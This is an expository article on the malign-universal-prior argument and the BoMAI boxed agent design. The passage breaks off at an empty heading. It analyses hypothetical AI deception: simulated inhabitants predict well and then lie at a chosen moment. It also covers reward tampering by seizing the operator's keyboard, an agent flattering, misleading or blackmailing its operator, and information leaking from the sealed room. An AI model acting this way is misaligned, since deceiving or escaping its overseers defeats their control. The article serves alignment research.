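# Agent designs built to resist malign priors and bridge-rule problems

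## Universal induction, bridge rules and the malign-prior argument

Universal induction, also called Solomonoff induction, is an idealised method for predicting data. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in 1964. The method considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, initially gives more credence to shorter programs, and then shifts credence towards the programs that predict correctly. No physical computer can fully carry it out, but theorists use it as a model of a very capable learner because it eventually predicts well on any data that a program could have generated.

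In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend), argued in the essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?* that such a predictor would be dangerous to rely on. Some short programs describe whole universes, and some of those universes contain intelligent beings. Those beings could predict our data accurately for a long time to gain our trust, then make a false prediction when it mattered. Other researchers have since proposed learners and question-answering systems that might withstand the attack, or that lack the feature of universal induction that makes it possible. To judge these designs, we need some of the predictor's mathematics, the details of the argument, and one fixed version of the attack to try on every design.

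### The universal prior and the Bayes mixture

A sequence predictor sees bits one at a time and assigns a probability to the next one. Its prior is the credence it gives each hypothesis before any data arrive. A universal prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and more to those with shorter programs. In the standard version, a program of $\ell$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell}$, the probability of producing it with $\ell$ fair coin tosses.

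Solomonoff's construction feeds random bits to a universal machine (a computer that can run any program) and considers the distribution of its outputs. Leonid Levin later used a weighted average over hypotheses instead. The two agree up to a constant factor, as Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) recall in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, so an argument can use whichever is more convenient.

The predictor learns by Bayesian updating. When a new bit arrives, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that bit, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. If hypothesis A gave the observed bit probability 0.9 and hypothesis B gave it 0.5, the odds of A against B improve by a factor of 1.8. Ten such bits improve them about 357-fold. If a hypothesis gave the observed bit probability zero, its weight drops to zero and stays there. Two hypotheses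 that have given the same probabilities to everything so far keep their starting odds, however much data comes in, and most of the problems below come from this fact.

To make a forecast, the predictor averages all hypotheses, each weighted by its current (posterior) probability. This average is the Bayes mixture. Write $\mu_i(x)$ for the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives to a whole sequence $x$, and $w_i$ for its prior weight. Then the mixture is

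$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)\;\ge\; w_i\,\mu_i(x)\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The inequality yields the method's main guarantee. Suppose a forecaster incurs $n$ bits of loss whenever it gave probability $2^{-n}$ to what happened. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis $i$ by at most $-\log_2 w_i$ bits. If hypothesis $i$ is a program of $K$ bits, the excess is at most $K$ bits, on every sequence, of any length. Sterkenburg (2026) proves this in one line in *Solomonoff Induction*. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives a similar result for sequences that a program generates without randomness, where the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program for the sequence.

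That is a strong guarantee, but it limits only the total number of errors, not when they occur. The predictor could make its few hundred permitted mistakes at the worst possible moments without violating the theorem.

A simpler predictor uses only the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model, the single hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. The choice between this predictor and the Bayes mixture matters when some hypotheses are untrustworthy. A bad hypothesis with 1% of the weight can change the Bayes mixture's forecast by at most one percentage point. It has no effect on a MAP predictor's forecast unless it has the largest single share of the weight, in which case it determines the whole forecast. However, a thousand bad hypotheses can jointly outweigh the good one in the mixture, even if each has far too little weight to be the MAP model.

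Sterkenburg argues that no prior is universal in the sense that the method's advocates want. They want a computable predictor that learns every computable pattern, and Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that none can exist. Given any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by computing the predictor's forecast at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave probability one half or less. The sequence is therefore a computable pattern, but the predictor never learns it. Levin's framework partly avoids this obstacle by including "semi-computable" hypotheses, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. This larger class contains a member that dominates all the others. But a forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, and that ratio is no longer semi-computable. A program can still approximate it, but can't determine whether its latest approximation is better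 than the one before.

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Changing the universal machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be large. Sterkenburg points out that, for a given sequence, the ratio between the probabilities from two universal priors can be any size, depending on the machines. Defenders can reply that different priors converge as data accumulate. They can also answer the complaint about computability by proposing a computable approximation. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that they cannot give both replies, because computable approximations need not converge on one another. This matters for the malign-prior argument, whose conclusion depends on differences of tens or hundreds of bits. A claim that one hypothesis is simpler than another by that much is relative to a machine, and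 nobody has a principled way to pick the machine.

### Acting on the predictions

A predictor only forecasts. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the agent that results from planning with a universal prior. Its hypotheses are world-models: each takes the history so far and an action, and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. With $e_t$ for the observation and reward at time $t$, $r_t$ for the reward alone and $m$ for the last time step, AIXI chooses

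$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{t:m}\mid \text{history},\,a_{t:m}).$$

From left to right, the formula alternates between choosing AIXI's best action and averaging over the world's possible responses, weighted by their probability under the Bayes mixture $\xi$. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result, updates the mixture's weights and plans again. AIXI is uncomputable, as is the prior it uses.

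An agent's experience tests its on-policy predictions, which concern actions it takes, but not its off-policy predictions, which concern actions it does not take. For example, a robot facing two doors might have a world-model that correctly predicts a small reward behind the left door and falsely predicts destruction behind the right one. If the robot plans with that model, it always goes left, so every observation agrees with the model and the model never loses weight for its false prediction. A pure predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next bit whatever it forecast.

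### Bridge rules

Suppose the data come from a camera on a laboratory roof. The hypothesis a physicist would like the predictor to find has two parts. The first is a simulation of the universe, with simple laws, a simple starting state and an enormous amount of computation. The universal prior counts only a program's length, not its running time, so simulating everything may take a shorter program than simulating a single city in detail. The second part is an instruction, "read the data from this camera", which is a bridge rule because it specifies which feature of the modelled world is the observer's data.

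The bridge rule takes many bits to specify because the laws of physics don't identify the camera, so the program has to pick out one small object in a huge simulated history. Picking one item out of $N$ equally simple candidates takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so choosing one star among $10^{22}$ takes about 73 bits. The rule must also specify the planet, the building, the device, the moment recording starts, and how the camera's electrical states map to an ordered sequence of ones and zeros. A different rule could replace the coordinates with a search for, say, the first object that behaves like a digital camera, but the program would then have to define a digital camera in terms of fields and particles.

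In a 2021 exchange beneath Michael Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano imagines that physics turned out to be the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. A dataset would then be the magnetisation of part of a hard drive, itself a messy, drifting pattern of cells. No rule as short as "output a 0 whenever a cell has three live neighbours" would come close to reading it. The program that runs the Game of Life is tiny, and the code for finding the hard drive would be much longer.

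The same imbalance appears when the data are a person's typing. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists four kinds of program that would predict the typing. The first simulates the person and the room, the second simulates the Earth, and the third simulates the whole universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and outputs what the person types in their simulation. Xu thinks the third kind may well be shorter than the first two, since the early universe was simpler than the present Earth, but picking out the typing is still a complicated step. The fourth kind might not need code for that step, because someone in the universe it simulates does the picking out.

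### The malign-prior argument

A malign hypothesis predicts well because agents inside it, the simulators, choose its outputs, and they can make its predictions wrong when that serves them. Christiano's argument that such hypotheses carry a great deal of weight depends on five premises, and people have raised serious doubts about each.

Xu first argues that a world that gives rise to agents takes little information to specify. He expects that Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with just two to four internal states can run physics rich enough for life. He then makes a rough estimate using the Game of Life. Programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language, and a friend of his puts the true content of the 6-byte version at about 4 bytes. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern inside an eight-by-eight square and 2 for a rule that samples one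 cell at long intervals. He rounds the total to 16 bytes and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. The known small patterns he cites grow forever or copy themselves, but he is guessing that a pattern of that size would lead to intelligent life, and he says he is no expert.

The simulators also have to control an output channel, the part of their world that the program reads and prints. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. Anyone able to move iron on and off the Moon could control that program's output. Simulators who had worked out their own physics could list the simplest ways of reading data from their world and send messages through many of them at once.

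Cohen, who co-designed the boxed myopic agent (a learner that works in a sealed room with its operator), objects in his *Response* that the simulators cannot know which channel is real. A Turing machine's output is write-only, so nothing inside the simulated world depends on it. He imagines a machine with 80 output instructions, each equally likely to mean "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". The simulators would then face $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which greater intelligence could not reduce. Christiano accepts this but denies that it matters. He argues that the simulators can ignore almost all readout rules, because those rules produce garbage. Among the rules that produce something coherent, the simulators need only reach a larger fraction than an ordinary camera reaches by accident, and they could use star-sized clumps of matter, particle collisions at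 unprecedented energies or a quadrillion cameras to do so. He grants that the ordinary camera has the advantage of coming earlier in history, when there are fewer other things to read. Christiano seems to have the stronger argument on this point, because the camera's builders knew nothing about the output channel either. But his estimate that deliberate beacons win "by a huge margin" is a judgement about a distribution over readout rules that nobody has computed.

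The simulators must also guess which predictors matter. They would concentrate on worlds where somebody uses a universal prior to make an important decision, especially worlds where the chosen universal machine gives the simulators' own universe a short description. The simulators thus benefit from the prior's dependence on the choice of machine. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring all the rest would let the simulators assign correspondingly more probability to the cases they care about, an advantage of roughly 30 to 40 bits. Christiano calls this the anthropic update.

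Cohen replies that a short program containing no agents could make the same update by sampling from the universal prior, but only among data used in important decisions. It would gain the same advantage without making deceptive predictions. Christiano thinks that writing the prior inside a program takes more bits than writing a universe where someone eventually thinks of it; Cohen thinks the description of the universe implicitly includes the same overhead. Their disagreement depends on the sizes of constants that neither side can calculate. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) raises a different worry, that the attack requires using the prior to take more power than understanding it well enough to control it. One reader answered that such gaps are common, since algorithms of very different efficiency often solve the same problem.

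Then the simulators have to predict well, possibly for years, by simulating our world, including the camera, and outputting what the camera records. As Xu acknowledges, nobody can predict well on every possible sequence, but the simulators only need to do so on the sequences that interest them. The simulation could use a lot of computation that they would rather use for other things. The prior doesn't penalise computation, and whether simulators could still win under one that does is a separate dispute.

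Last, the simulators start lying at a moment they choose. Xu argues that this switch adds nothing to the program's length, answering the obvious objection that a program that predicts correctly and then lies must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. The program specifies a universe, and the lie follows from what its inhabitants want, so the switch needs no code of its own. Simulators with different aims might cancel each other out, but a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple universe could hold most of the influence, and rival groups could bargain or take turns at random.

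Cohen doubts the last premise because the inhabitants may have a motive not to lie. If they believe that their world keeps running only because its output has been useful, they may expect a lie to end it, and he expects the faction that wants to go on existing to be much larger than the one that wants to gamble. But Christiano's argument needs only a small chance that a civilisation attempts the scheme. A 1% chance penalises the hypothesis by about 7 bits.

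None of this has been proved. A commenter on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) expects that some obstacle would defeat the attack if someone tried to formalise it, and adds that it may not apply to the approximations a real machine would have to use. Wyeth himself came to take the attack more seriously because universal induction leaves out the fact that the predictor is itself a computation inside the world it predicts, though he still has many reservations.

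Others think the universal prior is incidental. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction. Vanessa Kosoy, the mathematician behind infra-Bayesian physicalism, reached a similar view in a review of Xu's essay. She imagines a being whom wizards summon into a strange world. The being soon works out the laws of that world, but they do not explain why it is this being and not a milkmaid or a patch of sea. The hypothesis that somebody is simulating its point of view does explain this. Kosoy says the attack requires a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to reason about what other civilisations would do, and hypotheses that refer directly to the reasoner's own observations. Such hypotheses need bridge rules, and malign hypotheses have an advantage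 because their bridge rules add less complexity. She therefore expects that a robust defence will have to avoid hypotheses of this form. Naturalized induction, in which the reasoner treats its own computation as one more process in the world, aims to do this.

### A bit count

A count with made-up figures shows how the comparison works. Every number in the table is invented; only the arithmetic is real.

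| What has to be specified | Physics plus bridge rule | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the simulated world | 200 bits | 160 bits |
| Readout instruction | 250 bits (find the roof camera) | 40 bits (read one simple cell) |
| The inhabitants try the scheme and control that cell | none | 20 bits |
| They choose this camera's data over other data worth imitating | none | 200 bits |
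| Total | 450 bits | 420 bits |

The last two items in the simulators' column are probabilities, not program text. An event of probability $2^{-n}$ lowers a hypothesis's weight as much as $n$ more bits of code would, so each probability can be converted to bits and added to the program length.

The simulators' program has no bridge rule for the roof camera, but it still needs bits to locate the camera. The simulators have many predictors they might want to deceive, and if they spread their efforts over $2^{200}$ data streams, each stream gets a $2^{-200}$ share. They gain from the difference between 250 and 200 bits, which arises because they choose only among data that feed important decisions, while a bridge rule has to specify the camera's data among everything in the universe that could be read as data. Without that difference, the simulators would lose by 20 bits on these figures.

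Suppose that both hypotheses have predicted every bit of the camera's data so far with certainty. The data then cannot tell them apart, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{simulators}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{physics}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{2^{-420}}{2^{-450}}=2^{30}\approx 1.07\text{ billion}.$$

In general, an advantage of $k$ bits becomes a posterior ratio of $2^k$. Ten bits give about a thousand to one, and twenty about a million to one. The ratio depends only on the difference between the two hypotheses' total bit counts, so any bits they share cancel.

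The argument's conclusion is therefore strong but sensitive to small changes in description length. If the simulators' hypothesis took 240 bits instead of 200, physics would win by a thousand to one, and nobody knows the number well enough to call 240 unreasonable. Xu gives a reason to expect the simulators to have bits to spare. He guesses that the data before an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information about the world, so any hypothesis that fits them must be at least that long. Specifying a universe with agents would take at most a thousand bytes, leaving nearly the whole megabyte for details that make its inhabitants care about that decision. But the physics hypothesis may also need a megabyte to fit the data, and we can't infer anything about $k$ from the length of the part the two hypotheses share. Xu concedes that his reasoning may be backwards.

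Suppose the simulators lie about one bit. If we ignore all other hypotheses, the Bayes mixture gives the true value of that bit a probability of about one in a billion. When the true bit arrives, the lying hypothesis's probability drops to zero and physics becomes the most probable hypothesis, unless hypotheses with other simulators who have not lied yet are still more probable. By the guarantee from earlier in the section, the mixture's total loss is at most 450 bits more than that of the physics hypothesis. Each lie of this kind adds 30 bits, so there can be at most fifteen. Fifteen errors in a lifetime would be excellent for a predictor of tomorrow's weather, but the limit gives no protection if one of those errors is the answer to "is this program safe to run?"

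### One deviation, and two failures of another kind

The designs researchers offer in reply differ in almost everything, from the questions they answer to the priors they use, so comparing them requires testing them against the same attack. The one-deviation test gives each design a hypothesis that matches all past data and produces one chosen false output. It assumes that the simulators know the design in full and choose the output and the moment that serve them best. The design passes if the false output cannot do serious harm. It might never act on such an output, it might detect a disagreement among its hypotheses in time, or its prior might give hypotheses like this one too little weight to matter. The third defense would answer the bit count, while the first two would work even if Christiano is right about the weights.

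A malign hypothesis can mislead an agent with two kinds of false prediction. An on-policy false prediction is about the action the agent is about to take, so the next observation exposes it and the hypothesis can make it only once. An off-policy false prediction is about an action that the agent then avoids because of the prediction, as with the robot and the right-hand door. No observation exposes it, so the hypothesis keeps its weight and can repeat the prediction indefinitely. A design that relies for its safety on catching false predictions after the event has no protection against the off-policy kind.

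Two other failures resemble this one so closely that a remedy for them can be mistaken for a remedy for malign hypotheses. One is reward tampering. Suppose an operator rewards an AI system by typing a score on a keyboard, and the system works out that it could give itself the top score forever if it took control of the keyboard. This failure arises because the system's world-model is entirely correct, so a better prior would not prevent it. An agent with a better prior that contained no simulators would make the same prediction, perhaps sooner.

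A prediction can also make itself true. Suppose a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, and depositors rush to withdraw their money, causing the failure. An announcement that the bank was sound would also have come true. Each forecast is accurate once made, so scoring a system on accuracy does not favor the harmless one, and later data will never contradict either. The false output in the one-deviation test, by contrast, is wrong about the world, and anyone who could check it beforehand would see the error. Simulators could also exploit self-fulfilling predictions by choosing whichever suits them from several forecasts that would all come true. They would never have to lie, so a design that passed the one-deviation test would still be vulnerable to them.

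## The boxed myopic agent and how it learns

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is a variant of AIXI. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter presented it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) and extended the work in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). They mainly wanted to prevent reward tampering, not to defeat simulators, so they aimed for an agent with no reason to seek power in the outside world to control its own reward. The design still matters for the malign-prior argument because it limits what the agent can gain from outside events, and because a human mentor tests some predictions that the agent would never test on its own.

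### The room, the operator and the door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent's action is a short text shown on a screen. The operator reads it and types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The reply is the agent's observation. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, $m$, so its total reward is at most $m$.

The room has one door, and no information leaves while it is shut. The operator can press a button to open the door at any time, but the computer first completes the episode by filling every remaining step with an empty observation and a reward of 0. If the operator leaves after step 60 of a 100-step episode, the agent misses up to 40 points. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode, and a time limit stops any episode from lasting forever.

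The operator is there to judge results on tasks that need a person, such as proposing a research agenda, and not as a safety measure. An automatic scorer could handle simpler tasks. The zero-reward rule limits what the agent can be used for. In the comments on Cohen's announcement of the design, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Wei Dai imagined asking BoMAI whether some symptoms call for emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, giving it would make the operator leave and end the rewards, so the agent would answer no. Cohen agreed that the agent suits only tasks that an operator can score without leaving.

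Cohen and colleagues also sketch how to build the room, at a cost they consider well within the budget of a nation or a large company. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum around the glass, another between the concrete boxes, and a Faraday cage to block radio signals. The computer is set into the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the apparatus. The hardest leak to stop is vibration through the solid support that holds up the glass box. They suggest cancelling most of it and masking the rest with noise, but they leave the engineering unsolved.

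### Why the outside world is no use to the agent

The informal argument that BoMAI has no reason to seek power outside the room has four steps:

1. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise the reward of the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
3. By then the agent has received all of that episode's rewards.
4. So no effect on the outside world can help it to get more of the reward it is maximising.

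Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to leave and build a robot that holds down the reward key. AIXI adds up rewards over its whole future, so the plan might earn it reward for years. BoMAI would gain nothing, because the robot's key presses would count towards later episodes, which BoMAI ignores when planning the current one. It would also forfeit reward in the current episode because the operator left early.

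The argument does not rule out the agent seeking influence inside the room. The agent has an incentive to flatter or mislead the operator if that raises its score. Wei Dai worried that an operator might leave with a persuasive and harmful idea and spread it, even though the agent had not aimed at that result. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely because the agent's objective does not reward causing it.

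Blackmail is harder to dismiss, since the agent could use a threat about the outside world to get reward before the door opens. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat any threat by doing nothing once he leaves. That seems a good answer to an open threat, but a weaker one if the operator cannot tell which of his ordinary actions would carry out the threat.

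The four steps describe the real room, but the agent plans with a world-model that it has to learn. A model could match everything the agent has seen and still represent the reward as whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. Tampering with the memory after the door opens would then appear to increase the reward. Cohen and colleagues deal with such models separately, using a prior that penalises memory use and a further theorem about the agent's eventual beliefs.

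### Planning with one model and asking for help with all of them

At the start of episode $i$, BoMAI finds its MAP model $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ given the history $h_{<i}$ of all earlier episodes. It then chooses the policy (a rule for picking actions given what has happened so far) that this model predicts will earn most before the episode ends:

$$\pi_i^*\in\arg\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}(h_{<i}),\qquad V^\pi_\nu(h_{<i})=\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}\,\Big|\,h_{<i}\right].$$

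Here $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$ of episode $i$, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$. AIXI's formula instead sums rewards beyond the episode and averages over all the models.

Using the MAP model instead of averaging over all the models can change the decision. Suppose the leading model has 40% of the posterior weight and predicts 80 points from plan X and 70 from plan Y, while all the other models predict 10 from X and 60 from Y. BoMAI chooses X. An agent that averaged would expect 38 points from X and 64 from Y, and would choose Y.

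Exact planning takes an enormous amount of computation, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Paul Christiano pointed out in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that even with two options per step, an episode of $m$ steps would require $2^m$ evaluations of the model. He would bet on a group of $2^m$ humans to do better with the same resources. Cohen answered that a practical version would use a faster search that samples promising sequences, though someone would have to check that this change did not undermine the safety argument.

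Before each episode, the agent also decides whether to let a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, choose every action in that episode. BoMAI therefore needs beliefs about the mentor as well as about the world. It starts with a prior over possible mentor policies and updates it only on the mentor's actions, but it updates its world-models after every step, whoever is acting.

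The decision depends on how much the agent expects to learn by watching. Each hypothesis is now a pair $(\nu,\pi)$, a world-model and a guess at the mentor's policy. The agent imagines the mentor running the next episode, considers each way the episode might go, and measures how far each outcome would shift its weights over the pairs. The average shift is the expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\mathbb{E}_{h_i}\left[\sum_{\nu,\pi} w(\nu,\pi\mid h_{<i},h_i)\,\log\frac{w(\nu,\pi\mid h_{<i},h_i)}{w(\nu,\pi\mid h_{<i})}\right].$$

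In the formula, $h_i$ is a possible record of the coming mentor episode, drawn from the agent's own Bayes mixture, and $w(\nu,\pi\mid\cdot)$ is the posterior weight of the pair $(\nu,\pi)$. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The expected gain is one bit if two pairs have equal weight and a mentor episode would settle which is right, and it is zero if both pairs predict the same mentor episode.

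The agent then calls the mentor with probability

$$p_i=\min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i\},$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant that the designers choose. With $\eta=0.1$ and information measured in bits, an expected gain of one bit gives the mentor a 10% chance of running the episode.

BoMAI plans with a single model but uses all its models to decide when to ask the mentor for help. A model that isn't used for planning can therefore still lead BoMAI to ask for help if its predictions differ from those of the other models.

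### The prior-support assumption

All four theorems about BoMAI's performance assume that the agent gave the truth some weight at the start. Its world-models must include the true environment $\mu$, which is the distribution that the operator's replies and rewards actually come from, and its candidate policies must include the mentor's actual policy $\pi^h$. Bayesian updating cannot raise a weight of zero, however much evidence the agent sees. The theorems also need the prior to have finite entropy. Entropy measures the agent's uncertainty. For example, 1,024 equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 10 bits.

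Nobody knows which distribution is the true one, so the only way to be confident that the agent's set of models includes it is to include nearly everything. Cohen and colleagues suggest a set such as all computable functions. BoMAI therefore needs far too much computation to be practical. The operator's behaviour depends on their life outside the room between episodes, so an accurate model has to simulate the outside world too, and the agent must run it alongside a huge number of other models. A real computer could hold only a much smaller set, and the theorems would no longer apply if that set left out the true distribution.

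### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem limits how much the agent relies on its mentor. It bounds the expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}p_i^2\right]\le\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)},$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior and the expectation is taken in the true environment.

The proof uses the agent's initial uncertainty, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, to bound how much it explores. By its own beliefs, the agent can expect to gain at most that much information over its lifetime. Episode $i$ goes to the mentor with probability $p_i$, so it contributes at least $p_i\,\mathrm{IG}_i$ to the expected total. The exploration rule makes $\mathrm{IG}_i$ at least $p_i/\eta$, so the contribution is at least $p_i^2/\eta$. The expected sum of $p_i^2$ over all episodes is therefore at most $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$.

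That expectation is an average over every pair the agent initially considers possible. The true pair has weight $w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)$ in the average, and no other pair contributes a negative amount, so the expectation in the true world is at most $1/(w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu))$ times the average.

With 32 equally likely world-models, 32 equally likely mentor policies and $\eta=1$, the entropy is 10 bits and the true pair has a weight of 1/1,024, so the bound is 10,240. Each episode with at least a 50% chance of going to the mentor adds at least a quarter to the sum, so the expected number of such episodes is at most 40,960. If the true pair instead had a weight of $2^{-450}$, the invented figure used for the physics hypothesis in the earlier bit count, the bound would exceed $10^{135}$ for any prior with at least one bit of entropy.

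Cohen and colleagues describe the exploration probability as going "rapidly to 0", and say that the theorem essentially makes it shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{i}$. This is true of the long-run trend, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of when the agent will need little help. The probability can still jump back up, though more and more rarely. The theorem also doesn't limit the total number of mentor episodes. If the probability $p_i$ were $1/i$, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the probabilities would add up to infinity, and the agent would keep calling its mentor forever, though less and less often.

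Two more theorems show that, with probability 1, the MAP model's predictions for an episode converge to the true probabilities, both when the agent follows its own plan and when the mentor acts.

The result for the agent's own plan follows from Hutter's earlier theorem that a MAP predictor of a sequence converges to the truth if the truth has positive prior weight. The theorem applies because an agent's history is such a sequence. Once the probability of a mentor episode has fallen below one half, any error about the agent's own behaviour adds at least half its size to the overall prediction error. Since the overall error vanishes, the error about the agent's own behaviour must vanish too.

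Accuracy about the mentor's behaviour takes more work to prove, because the mentor acts less and less often. Suppose the MAP model and the true model differ by $\varepsilon$ in the probability they give to some course of a mentor episode. With probability 1, the posterior weight of the true pair never falls below some positive number $z$. The MAP model, paired with the mentor's actual policy, has at least as much weight. Neither is negligible in the agent's beliefs, so the agent expects a mentor episode to shift its weights noticeably, and the expected information gain is at least

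$$\tfrac12\,z^3\,\varepsilon\left(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

A persistent disagreement would therefore keep the exploration probability above some positive level. The first theorem rules that out, so the disagreement must shrink to zero.

The constants again make the bound weak. If $z$ is one half and the models disagree by 20 percentage points, the formula guarantees an information gain of about 0.00014. If $z$ is 0.01 instead, the guarantee is 125,000 times smaller. The agent cannot work out how its expected information gain relates to its prediction error, so it cannot infer from a low exploration probability how accurate its model is.

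Still, this theorem implies that BoMAI will eventually discard some false predictions that a self-taught planner might never test. The robot described earlier always went left because of a false prediction about the right-hand door. If a mentor would sometimes go right, that prediction cannot stay in the MAP model indefinitely, because the disagreement about what would happen keeps raising the chance of a mentor episode. If the mentor would also always go left, the prediction remains untested.

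The last of the four theorems is about reward. In the limit, and with probability 1, BoMAI does at least as well as its mentor would:

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^B}_\mu(h_{<i})-V^{\pi^h}_\mu(h_{<i})\right]\ge 0,$$

where $\pi^B$ is BoMAI's full behaviour, including the episodes it hands over. The proof combines the two accuracy results. The MAP model is nearly right about what the agent's plan will earn and about what the mentor would earn, and the agent picked its plan because the model rated it at least as highly as any other, including the mentor's. If each estimate is off by at most 0.1 points, the plan can fall short of the mentor's true reward by at most 0.2, and this margin shrinks to zero.

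Both values in the theorem start from the same history, so the theorem compares the agent with a mentor who takes over in the agent's current situation, not one who was in charge from the beginning. An agent that spoiled its own prospects early on could therefore still satisfy the theorem.

Cohen and colleagues call the result human-level intelligence but expect the agent's performance to be vastly superhuman. They reason that no person learns everything they could from their observations, so an agent given enough data about cancer could propose research beyond its mentor's ability. They present this as speculation, and no theorem covers it.

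Reward also measures only what the operator thinks of the answers. Christiano objected that such a system gives "answers that look good to a human" rather than good ones. In response, Cohen proposed repeating the process. For example, a cancer researcher could ask for a proposal, test it outside the box, and come back better able to judge the next one.

### Why a person does the exploring

An agent that explored on its own could in principle learn about actions no mentor would take, but in a dangerous world some of those actions are irreversible. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

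Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that are guaranteed, in every computable environment, to eventually act as well as possible from their situation at that point. They prove that, for any given event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which the paper calls "incapacitated".

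This is because the agent can never stop trying things. Suppose it has jumped off a cliff a hundred times and survived. There is a computable environment, identical to the real one so far, in which the hundred-and-first jump brings maximum reward forever. An agent that stopped at a hundred would fail in that environment, so an agent with the guarantee has to keep jumping. If each jump has a 1% chance of killing it, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 of them. The proof assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, but all existing agents with this guarantee behave the same way even without that assumption.

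A more cautious agent loses the guarantee. AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward, and it may stop exploring permanently. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives half a point. Another gives nothing until some unknown time, which may never come, and a full point after that. An agent that tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and does not try it again. Occasional random actions do not solve this problem, because they can miss features of the world that appear only at very rare moments.

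BoMAI's room would not make self-directed exploration safe, because the four-step argument applies only to an agent that acts for the current episode's reward, and an exploring agent acts to gain information. When Wei Dai asked why the system needed a human explorer, Cohen answered that the cleverer automatic methods he had considered were insatiably curious, so an agent using one would have to try killing everyone in case that was a cheat code.

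Cohen and colleagues observe that handing exploration to a mentor is pointless unless we can rely on the mentor not to cause the disasters we fear from the agent. Later agents that defer to a mentor also depend on this. The mentor need not be an expert or recognise every danger, since a dangerous sequence of actions may be too complicated or unfamiliar for a person to think of. But a timid or mediocre mentor lowers the standard that the reward theorem guarantees and leaves more of the agent's predictions untested.

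Cohen and colleagues also respond to the concern that needing a human mentor might defeat the purpose of building a general intelligence. They say many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor because requests for help become rare. Owners who are satisfied with BoMAI's performance could also dismiss the mentor, but they would then have no guarantee that the agent would keep improving.

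## The proof that the boxed agent eventually becomes unambitious

Nothing outside BoMAI's room can change the current episode's reward, but the agent plans with a learned model that might represent the reward wrongly while predicting everything correctly. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter give an example of such a model. They then choose a prior that penalises such models and prove that the agent will probably discard them if an assumption about computer memory is true.

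### The memory-cell model

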